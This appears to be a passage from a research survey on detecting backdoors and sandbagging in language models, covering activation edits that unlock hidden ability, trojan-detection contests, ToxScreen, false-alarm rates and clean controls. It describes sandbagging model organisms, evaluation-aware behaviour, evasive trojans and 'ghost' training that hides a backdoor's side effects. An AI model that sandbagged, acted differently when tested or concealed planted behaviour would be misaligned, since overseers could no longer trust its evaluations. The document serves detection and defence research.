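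Che and colleagues also found that tampering success on the first biology test only weakly predicted results on a second test from the institute, after they controlled for the general correlation between the two. Auditors should therefore be wary of treating one feared behavior as a proxy for the rest. All 65 models came from the same base model. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many tampering attacks and defenses in one toolkit, which should make wider comparisons easier.

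### Restoring an ability with one edit to the activations

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, used a more precise intervention than noise. They made three open models of seven or eight billion weights answer science questions wrongly under certain conditions. One version did so whenever the prompt announced an evaluation. It learned this from six wordings of the announcement and also responded to a seventh that was not in its training, so its trigger was broader than a fixed phrase.

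For each model, they averaged the activations on 40 questions under honest and sandbagging conditions. The difference between the averages gave a direction v, scaled to length 1. They then edited the activations h at one layer while the model was sandbagging:

h ← h + (t − h · v)v

Here t is the activations' average position along v when the model is honest. The edit moves the activations to that position and leaves their components at right angles to v unchanged.

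The edit restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 models, with a median of 96%. Those 28 included 13 of the 15 models that responded to an announced evaluation. The edit failed on all 15 models that had received further training called circuit breaking. This training makes many layers rewrite the activations whenever the password is absent, and no edit to a single direction at a single layer could undo that.

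The choice of layer to edit also mattered in the other models. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that early layers write a sandbagging signal into the activations, and a later layer uses it to choose the answer. Later layers can undo an edit made too early, and an edit made after the model has chosen its answer has no effect. In one Llama model, the edit worked at layers 11 to 19.

The method is limited because it needs activations from honest answers. An auditor who could already make the model answer honestly could just measure its score. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the correct answers alone would be enough to find the edit.

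They also restored full accuracy, even in the circuit-broken models, by storing the internal data that the password produces and inserting it when the model read a question. They prove that this gives the same answers as typing the password. More usefully, a wrong password worked just as well. Data from `|DEPLOYMENT-0000|` unlocked models trained on `|DEPLOYMENT-7731|`, so an auditor who guessed the general format could have unlocked them with an ordinary prompt.

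### Behavior with no answer key

In the sandbagging experiments, the auditor has a list of correct answers, so the search could use the probability of the correct answer as its score s. The auditor could then test the perturbation on new questions. The perturbation can't contain answers to questions the optimizer never used, so a large improvement on them would be good evidence of hidden ability. But it wouldn't show that the model had been sandbagging, since honest models sometimes improve too.

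*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect when nobody knows a model's true ability. It avoids this problem, and the need to perturb the model, by asking the same harmless questions under two conditions. In one, the prompt claims that the test is a proxy for dangerous abilities and that a high score will lead to their removal. The experiment counts only questions that the model answered correctly without this claim, so wrong answers with it suggest a willingness to sandbag.

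An auditor looking for a hidden harmful act has no correct answer to compare the model's output with, and random perturbations don't help much in working out what to look for. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes adding noise to the activations of three kinds of models trained to keep secrets. Even with the best layer and noise level for each kind, the resulting answers didn't significantly help auditors discover the secrets.

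Perturbations can do more once someone has identified the behavior. *Routing Subspaces* (2026) studies models that seem to have lost a bad behavior when the prompt looks like a test but still show it in ordinary use. The method compares activations on the two kinds of prompts and adjusts the part that differs. A summary under another title, *A Fine-Tuning-Installed Routing Subspace Controls Eval vs Deploy Behavior Across Model Families* (2026), reports that this narrowed the gap between the two kinds of prompts in 11 of 12 combinations of model design and behavior, while using random directions did not. But the researchers already knew which behavior to measure and had prompts that showed it.

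A plain instruction may work better than a perturbation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that outputs a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while steering its activations was less effective. *Steering Awareness* (2025) also found that fine-tuned models could detect when they were being steered, although this didn't help them resist it.

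Even if an auditor makes a model act as if it were not being tested, the harmful behavior may depend on another condition. For the misaligned GPT-4o, that condition was a system prompt about coding.

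## What have trojan-detection contests and benchmarks shown?

In a trojan-detection contest, the organizers choose the backdoors, the clean models and often the threshold, whereas researchers who test their own detector make those choices themselves. The organizers train a pool of models, plant backdoors (which they usually call trojans) in about half of them, and release some with labels so that entrants can develop their methods. They then score each entry on models whose labels they have kept secret.

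### ROC curves and AUC

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score, and someone has to choose a threshold for flagging. Suppose a detector scores three poisoned models at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Flag every model above | Poisoned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.45 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

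A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of poisoned models caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here the poisoned model scores higher in eight of the nine such pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

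The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so organizers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold. But an auditor with one suspect model has nothing to rank it against, and needs a threshold to decide whether a score of 0.6 is worrying. Even an excellent AUC doesn't provide that threshold.

### TrojAI

The largest set of contests was TrojAI, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 datasets containing 19,264 models. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and then language models in 2024. Entrants submitted software, and a government laboratory ran it offline on the hidden models.

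Trigger inversion and weight analysis were the dominant approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. For six rounds, the table compares the best AUC listed for trigger inversion and related methods with the AUC of one team's classifier trained on weight statistics.

| Round | Type of model | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight statistics |
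|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.93 | not listed |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | 0.95 | not listed |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Botnet traffic detectors | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 | not listed |

TrojAI originally ranked entries by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities that the organizers switched to AUC. That made it easier to compare detectors, but it removed the reward for giving probabilities an auditor could trust. On botnet traffic, the weight-statistics detector had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

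Several TrojAI teams searched inside the network. Their work produced FeatureRE, the feature-space detector for image classifiers, and TIJO, which targets models that answer questions about pictures. The backdoors TIJO looks for need one trigger in the image and another in the text. TIJO searches for the image trigger in the features that the vision component passes on, because the pixels are too far removed from the rest of the model. This raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a separate benchmark of such models.

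For text classifiers, the Purdue team's PICCOLO replaced each unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly. It then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to the most probable words. PICCOLO won two rounds and reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models. It searches the input rather than the deeper layers, but it uses the same trick of temporarily allowing inputs that no one could type.

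The perfect score on language models came from the Purdue team's BAIT, which looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model then continues with the same text almost every time, as it would if it had memorized a fixed payload. Across 125 language models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98. Five optimization methods, some of which adjust continuous stand-ins for words, averaged 0.61, but their task was harder because the experimenters made them search for an unknown trigger and payload together.

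That round was also small, with only 12 hidden models. If six were clean, a detector that flagged none of those six could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. The round was also easy, because the models had memorized their triggers as fixed strings. Given the word "mercury", one would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The organizers later trained models with varying payloads, which answered the question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a fictional product. BAIT would have much less to find in such a model, and the final report's table of trigger-inversion scores ends with the April 2024 round.

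This helps explain why Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security problem despite the perfect score. They say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, but note that it assumes the trigger's effect in feature space is consistent and small. The shortcut hypothesis makes much the same assumption. Weight analysis was fast and did best on small models when the team had reference models to learn from, but got worse as models grew. Methods needed substantial rework for each new type of model. In one object-detection round, entrants had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners for image classifiers would have taken 50 hours on average.

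The TrojAI teams also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors could miss a lot.

### The 2022 challenge and evasive trojans

TrojAI's organizers planted the backdoors themselves. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also invited entrants to plant backdoors that existing detectors would miss. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes 3,000 image classifiers made for the main detection track, half of them poisoned. To make these backdoors hard to find, the organizers started from clean networks and penalized the poisoned versions for differing from them.

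Older detectors did badly. Neural Cleanse, which searches the input pixels for a trigger, had an AUC of 0.737, and artificial brain stimulation, which raises the activations of individual neurons, had 0.629. The winning team trained a small model on simple statistics of each layer's weights, without using inputs or activations, and reached 0.9998.

In the evasion track, entrants trained 200 poisoned networks that had to respond to their triggers at least 97% of the time. Each entry's score was the highest AUC that any of three known detectors achieved against it. Ordinary backdoors scored 0.941, and the best entry scored 0.493, no better than guessing. For a final round, the organizers used one of the top three evasion methods to make 1,000 new networks, half of them poisoned. The detector Artificial Brain Stimulation scored 0.490 on these, while two teams scored 1.00, one of them with a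 classifier that took the networks' weights as input.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that trojans that evade today's detectors may not evade future ones. But the contest favored the defenders, because the attackers had designed their trojans to evade three older detectors and couldn't respond to the winning ones. In the main track, the defenders could also learn from 1,000 labeled networks made in the same way as the hidden ones. An auditor with one downloaded model has no such training set, so the near-perfect scores of the weight-based methods don't show that they would beat an activation search in an audit.

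Two other tracks showed that a payload can be much easier to identify than a trigger. The best team named the target label in 98.6% of poisoned networks. But when entrants had to mark where the trigger patch went, the best team's overlap with the true area was 28.4% (100% is a perfect match).

### The 2023 challenge: the payload without the trigger

The gap was even wider in the 2023 challenge, which used language models. The organizers fine-tuned a Pythia model to produce 100 harmful strings, or payloads, each in response to ten different triggers. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Its payload was a command that would sabotage a computer's command line. Entrants received the weights of the poisoned and original models, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

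*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) explains the two scores, both from 0 to 1. The reverse-engineered attack success rate measures how closely the model's output for the entrant's trigger matches the payload. Recall measures how closely the entrant's triggers match the planted ones.

| Method | Attack success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ, which adjusts embeddings | 0.052 | 0.105 |
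| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences in the style of the known triggers | not listed | 0.14 to 0.17 |

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token in a candidate trigger, then tests a sample of them and keeps the best. The contest winners could make the model write almost any of the payloads, but the triggers they found were no more similar to the planted ones than random sentences were.

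Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, who won the track for the smaller model, offer the explanation in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that many strings can force a given output, and nothing in the optimization favors the one the attacker used. When they started the search at planted triggers, it stayed at only about 33% of them in the model used for the final scores and 5.5% in the practice model. From the rest, it moved to a nearby string that produced the payload more reliably. A search that moves away from the planted trigger even when it starts there is unlikely to find it from a random starting point.

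An auditor doesn't need the exact trigger to flag a model, so producing the payload might be enough. But an optimizer can also force strings out of models that have no backdoor, so producing the payload would count as evidence only if it were much harder to do with the original model. The contest didn't score that comparison. Straznickas and colleagues point out that real defenders also wouldn't have the list of payloads, any of the triggers, or necessarily the original model.

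Of the methods in the table, PEZ is the most similar to the activation search. It adjusts continuous embeddings but moves them to the nearest real tokens at each step, which the activation search does not do. PEZ's low score is weak evidence against searching embeddings, because standard GCG did almost as badly and the organizers had trained the models to resist both. The winning team changed GCG mainly by using better settings and an objective that focused on the payload's least likely token.

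The same team did use activations in a separate track on jailbreaks. They subtracted a model's average activations during a refusal from those during harmful answers, then looked for prompts that moved the model's activations in the direction of that difference. The objective was too noisy and required too much compute to optimize well, though it helped them sort good samples from bad ones.

They also found that a search for one payload's trigger went much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated payload, sometimes finishing in one to three steps. They could not explain the effect, but it may mean that backdoors planted together share some internal structure, much like the features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in several backdoored models. An activation search might exploit that structure.

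It isn't known whether triggers would be harder to recover from larger models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) proposes that the gap between producing a payload and recovering its trigger grows with model size, but leaves testing this to future experiments.

### The 2024 contest and the value of related models

In 2024, another contest asked entrants to find triggers that work on every prompt. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest's five models, which were copies of Llama-2-7B trained with poisoned human feedback, each with its own trigger. Entrants submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model, and a reward model scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones. Sheshadri and colleagues later repaired the five models.

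| Triggers | All five models | Fifth model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 1.8 |
| Planted by the organizers | −37.7 | −7.5 |
| First place, TML | −33.4 | −6.7 |
| Second place, Krystof Mitka | −29.7 | −7.3 |
| Third place, Cod | −20.4 | 0.3 |

The top two entrants compared the models with each other. All five models had started from the same weights, and each was trained on its own trigger thousands of times, so the embeddings of its trigger tokens should have moved further than in the other four copies. For each model, TML listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in each of the other copies and kept the tokens on all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. A set of 33 candidates allows about 39 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary.

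Mitka used a similar comparison and recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. For the fifth model, the comparison picked out "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organizers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka guessed "GlobalWarmingIsReal", missing only the exclamation mark. On that model, every team except Mitka and TML scored above −1.3.

Cod combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates the best candidates so far. It did respectably on four models without comparing embeddings across models, so having related models wasn't essential, but it made a large difference. Rando and colleagues think a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors. An auditor might have the public base model to compare embeddings with, but an attacker could defeat this comparison by leaving the embeddings unchanged during fine-tuning.

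The embeddings compared here are part of the model's weights, so comparing them did not involve searching for a perturbation. Mitka did use last-layer activations to choose which orderings of the candidate tokens to try. But no team relied only on analyzing the model's internals, an approach Rando and colleagues list as a direction for future work.

The planted trigger was again not the only one that worked. For the fourth model, TML used gradients to find a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and made the answers more harmful, scoring −7.1 compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger.

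### What the scores leave out

Contests have used strong backdoors. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of the training data, although earlier work had found 5% to be enough, and they ask whether the winning methods would still work at a lower rate. The 2022 challenge rejected any evasive backdoor that worked less than 97% of the time. But according to Reese and colleagues, the benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024) showed that even backdoors with low success rates can make jailbreaks much more effective. The benchmark covers seven defenses and four kinds of attack on language models, including poisoned data and direct changes to activations.

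The contests also used a narrow range of triggers. TrojAI's text triggers were words and short phrases, and the 2024 contest limited entrants to triggers of at most 15 tokens. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists others that depend on sentence structure, punctuation, topic, archaic style or a sequence of turns in a conversation. It lists no known defense for several of the attacks it covers, including one spread over several turns. An activation search shouldn't depend on the form of the trigger, which could be its main advantage over the contests' winning methods, but none of the contests tested that.

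Contest organizers train the clean and poisoned models with the same code and similar data, so the clean models are unusually alike and a detector can learn what is normal for that one process. Most of the winning entries in 2022 even used different methods for different datasets and network designs. Clean models in a public repository vary far more, because people have fine-tuned them on data as different as medical notes and role-play. The sandbagging auditing game came closer to this variety by giving harmless quirks to models that weren't sandbagging, and its blue team misjudged most of the models. ToxScreen's matched controls can show whether a detector is reacting to the backdoor or to the fine-tuning.

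Of these contests, only the 2022 challenge let attackers prepare for particular detectors, and none of those detectors measured the smallest perturbation to a model's activations. Newer benchmarks don't test that kind of detector against prepared attackers either. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) rates attacks on language models for effectiveness and stealth. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports on a European Space Agency contest in which entrants reconstructed triggers hidden in time-series forecasting models.

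## Why do clean models raise false alarms?

Mishra and colleagues' steering experiments showed that changing a clean chat model's activations can bring out the behavior an auditor fears. Because of this jailbreak confound, an auditor can't treat a successful search as a sign of tampering.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, measured how easily changes to activations produce unsafe answers in 12 open models with no planted backdoor. They added random numbers to the activations at one layer at a time while the model answered 100 harmful requests. They rescaled the numbers to have the same mean and spread as the activations, so each change was about as long as the activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 89% of the requests got an unsafe answer at one or more of its 28 layers. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct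 was 96%. At the most vulnerable layer, the figures were 45% for Qwen and 41% for Llama. Using one gradient step to choose the change raised these single-layer figures to 74% and 82%, and nearly every request then got an unsafe answer at some layer.

A much shorter perturbation can also change a clean model's output, and that false alarm is harder to dismiss. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B, which often answers confidently and wrongly when it doesn't know something. Kazei optimized a single vector to make the model open with words it uses when declining to answer, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". On 201 held-out questions, a vector 0.12 times as long as the activations changed the opening 54% of the time, and one 0.21 times as long did so 97% of the time. Kazei added the vector after the last layer, where any model's output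 is easy to change. When the model finished its answers to 30 questions, a judge counted only 30% of them as real refusals. A search that scores the probability of "Sure" could also report a misleadingly short distance in a clean model, because the opening can change without the rest of the answer following it.

Even a strange payload doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) found that the longest text an attacker can dictate grows in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls. So an optimizer that can change enough activations could probably make a clean model write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". It would be more suspicious if a small change at a few tokens produced that sentence on many different prompts.

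So the evidence has to come from a norm or pattern that is unusual for clean models. Some clean models are extreme. An abliterated model no longer refuses harmful requests, so the smallest perturbation that makes it comply has length zero, even without a backdoor.

### Backdoors and jailbreaks in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues found the same confound when they searched for triggers in the input. They built the roughly 800 backdoored models in ToxScreen, released in July 2026, from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The payloads include lost refusals, hostility about one named person, harmful messages labeled as safe, and very negative answers. The defender has the weights and a behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

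Hughes and colleagues tried four ways of recovering the trigger, three of which used gradients to search for a prompt that brings out the payload. One was GCG, the token-replacement search from the 2023 contest, which looked for five tokens that would make the model begin with "Sure, here is". Another was a version of GCG that looked for tokens that moved the activations away from the direction associated with refusing. None of the three recovered a planted trigger, and they instead found strings that jailbroke the model.

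The fourth method, a token look-up, used no optimization. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. It made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 97% of harmful requests and OLMo-3-7B with 87%.

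The look-up was easier because the pool contained the trigger and every candidate went in the position where the attacker had trained it. The result shows that a working trigger often stands out once someone tries it. For a single token such as "pls", an auditor could try the whole vocabulary, though even the reduced pool required about 3.6 million answers per model. A sweep of single tokens would never include a phrase such as "the year is 2027".

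The trigger also has to stand out from the other tokens that work. In the Llama-3.1-8B model with the refusal backdoor, non-trigger tokens had a median success rate of 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank meant nothing. In another Qwen3-4B model, with a refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th.

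Hughes and colleagues see some good news in this, because a model that almost any string can jailbreak is abnormal and nobody should deploy it. That advice is sound, but the abnormality doesn't show that the model has a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning may also leave a model with weak refusals.

Some backdoors were easier to notice because inputs other than their intended trigger also activated them. One Llama-3.1-8B model had learned to stop refusing requests when a prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, with success rates of up to 97%.

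ToxScreen searched over inputs and didn't measure a perturbation norm, so its error rates don't apply to the activation search. But the activation search could fail for the same reason. An optimizer that searches for the easiest way to produce a behavior will find a jailbreak if that is easier than finding the backdoor, and there are many more ways to produce a behavior by changing activations than by changing the input.

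### A filter based on curvature

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how each candidate affects the link between the model's weights and its refusals. The measure starts with a number B for how strongly the model is refusing, which is the position of its activations h along a refusal direction d of length 1:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here θ stands for the weights in the model's last few layers and x for the input. The gradient of B with respect to θ shows how much each weight matters to the refusal. The next step is to ask how that gradient changes when the input changes slightly, which requires a second derivative:

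M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

M is a very large matrix. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the most by which it can stretch any small change to the input. Hughes and colleagues expect σ₁ to be large when a model is refusing in the normal way and to fall when a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism. A candidate c therefore gets the ratio:

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

If adding the candidate lowers σ₁ from 10 to 2, the ratio ρ is 0.2. The names Trump and Obama had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22 in the model with the Biden backdoor. Most ordinary tokens that jailbroke a model had ratios above 0.8. Requiring a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all of the planted ones.

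This is promising because it suggests that a backdoor and a jailbreak reach the same behavior by different means. But the paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its method description and 0.80 in its results, and it reports no error rates for either on held-out models. Its plot also averages the planted triggers over several kinds of attack, which could hide individual failures. The filter also needs candidates to score. An auditor could try computing the same ratio with a perturbation in place of a token, to see whether the perturbation bypasses the refusal mechanism or just pushes hard against it.

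### Side effects of planting a backdoor

A backdoor can also change how a model behaves without the trigger. On four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, ToxScreen's backdoored models stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of their clean controls on average. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the gap reached 10 points. Refusal backdoors lowered the score, and the two backdoors that made answers more negative raised it. But an auditor without the clean control wouldn't know what score to expect, and ordinary fine-tuning could also change the score.

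Hughes and colleagues then tried to suppress such side effects, as an attacker might. Their "ghost" training teaches the payload on prompts with the trigger while holding the model close to the original on clean prompts:

loss = α × (error on the payload) + β × (change in activations on clean prompts) + γ × (change in output probabilities on clean prompts)

This training worked in the smaller models for the payload that makes answers very negative, which appeared on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and 3% of those without. For refusal backdoors, average success was about 9%, down from 39% under ordinary training. All the Llama-3.1-8B models collapsed, with one reasoning score dropping from about 78% to 25%, roughly the level of guessing. The training also took about twice the compute because it keeps two models in memory.

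The experiment measured whether the backdoors survived, but not whether detectors then missed them. The results suggest that side effects are harder to avoid for some payloads than for others. A lack of side effects isn't a sign that a model is clean.

### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

One detector in the next section catches 91.4% of backdoored models and flags 9.7% of clean ones. Suppose it scans a repository of 100,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor. It would flag about 91 of the backdoored models and about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 0.9% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

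In general, if a share p of models have a backdoor, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, then:

share of flagged models with a backdoor = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

With one backdoored model in 100, this comes to 8.7%. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models. The reviews and scans described earlier found no such attack on widely used systems, so even one in 1,000 may be too high for an arbitrary download. If there is reason to distrust the supplier, that figure could be much too low.

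A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of a backdoor by d/f, or about 9.4. A second detector with the same error rates would multiply them by 9.4 again if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two flags would then raise a one-in-1,000 chance of a backdoor to about 8%. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, because a clean model's weak refusals could set off both detectors.

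Passing the detector also lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, about one in 10,500 of the models that pass has one. This is useful to someone choosing among many models, though the estimate assumes that the attacker did nothing to evade the detector.

If one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.09% for most flagged models to have one. Raising the detection rate from 91.4% to 100% would hardly help, because in the first example it would add nine true positives and leave more than 9,000 false positives.

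### How many clean models a test needs

Researchers rarely test enough clean models to show that a false alarm rate is that low. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarms on n independent clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, the highest rate consistent with seeing no alarms at 95% confidence.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false alarm rate |
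|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 800 | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The first row applies to the trigger scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Matsuoka reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed payloads and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The second row applies to BAN, the image-classifier detector that flagged none of 60 clean models. Both results are good, but neither comes close to ruling out a false-alarm rate at which false alarms would far outnumber true detections in a large repository.

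Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean models with no alarms, or about 4,700 with one alarm. The models also have to resemble those the auditor will meet. Three thousand copies of one model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, would mostly show how the detector treats that model.

Detectors can raise many more false alarms on public models than on laboratory ones. *SecurityNet* (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on publicly available image classifiers and flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The researchers examined the triggers that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed and concluded that every alarm was false. These mistakes were easy to spot once a person inspected the triggers, but a reviewer would find it much harder to judge a trigger that is a list of 4,096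 numbers to add to a layer's activations.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an early test of a scanner on eight language models, five of them clean. The scanner marked all five clean models as suspicious, including Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, because each showed some anomaly. The developers have since changed its rules, and they say that this small panel doesn't measure its accuracy. The test still shows that a tool that looks for any anomaly can easily flag clean models.

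### Why thresholds don't carry over

The perturbation length needed in clean versions of one model can't be used for another, because activation lengths vary between models. At the layers used for the experiments, Kazei measured average activation lengths of 1,640 in Qwen3-1.7B, 326 in Gemma 2 2B and 39 in Llama 3.2 3B. A perturbation of length 39 would be about 2% of the average activation length in Qwen, 12% in Gemma and 100% in Llama.

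The scale of activations also changes within a model. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation lengths grow exponentially with depth, and that models from the same family follow different patterns. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore express the strength of a change relative to activation length. An auditor should express perturbation norms the same way.

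Dividing by the length corrects only for scale. Two clean models may still differ in how firmly they refuse, so one may need twice the relative push of the other. A threshold fitted to firmly refusing models would flag many weakly refusing ones, like the third model in the earlier toy example. Clean image classifiers have a similar problem when some labels have natural features that are easy to produce.

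False alarms can depend as much on the training recipe as on the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested a detector that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and looks for tokens that the new weights respond to unusually strongly. The detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all the backdoored models in that test.

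This kind of correction depends on knowing the typical size of a clean model's weight changes, and that size varies more in some families than in others. In clean fine-tunes of SmolLM2-360M, it ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times the median, compared with 0.60 to 1.27 times in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A suspect model at 0.7 times the median would look odd among the SmolLM2 models but normal among the Qwen models.

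A detector can raise more false alarms on models with fewer labels. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested a detector on 48 clean image classifiers. The detector wrongly flagged 41.7% of those with ten labels and 8.3% of those with many more. It reports a backdoor when two separate analyses point to the same label, which happens by chance more often when there are only ten.

Thresholds can also miss real backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Detectors that worked on moderately trained backdoors performed poorly on those trained very lightly or very heavily, and one detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on one dataset.

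*HalluProbe* (2026), a detector for models that answer questions about pictures, is at least one encouraging exception. Its accuracy barely changed when the researchers set the threshold on one underlying model and applied it to another, or set it on one attack and applied it to others. They think this is because the method separates the scores of clean and backdoored models so widely that the exact threshold hardly matters. A gap that wide in chat models would make calibration much less of a problem, but nobody has shown that detectors based on the shortcut hypothesis produce one.

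### Replacing a missing clean control

Comparing a suspect model with the public model it came from can produce false detections. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and used several methods to turn the difference between each backdoored model and the original into a ranked list of words. For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers.

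Checking these controls ruled out two apparent successes. One method had ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so the ranking showed that the model had learned to recognize the phrase, not that the phrase triggered any behavior. Another readout had produced words associated with refusing, which looked like a sign of a refusal backdoor, but the same words appeared in the control.

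ToxScreen's controls are less strict because their training data left out the poisoned examples, which contained the trigger. They can show the general effect of fine-tuning, but they can't distinguish a backdoor from familiarity with the trigger phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't build the stricter kind of control, a model that has seen the trigger but has no backdoor.

An auditor can fine-tune the public model several times on harmless data and measure how much the results vary. Khilar used about five of these clean fine-tunes and found that they didn't need to share the suspect model's task. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the vocabulary similarly, with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score reflected the public model. In the three cases Khilar compared, adjusting the score for the clean models identified the trigger every time, while the raw score never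 did.

Five clean models are enough to remove a shared pattern but too few to set a strict threshold. Suppose the auditor flags a suspect model whenever it needs a smaller perturbation than all five. If the suspect is also clean and its training was similar, each of the six models is equally likely to need the smallest perturbation, so the false alarm rate is 1/6, or about 17%. With n clean models the rate is 1/(n + 1), so a rate of 0.1% would require 999 clean models. An auditor can use fewer by assuming that the perturbation sizes follow a particular curve, such as a bell curve, but five models are too few to check that assumption in the tail, where the threshold lies.

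If nobody knows which model the suspect came from, the auditor can try to build a reference from the suspect itself. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume to be clean, possibly from a different family. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations:

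minimize the average over prompts x of Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

The sum runs over the layers. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model should learn the suspect model's normal computation without its hidden rule. Haselhorst and colleagues then look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

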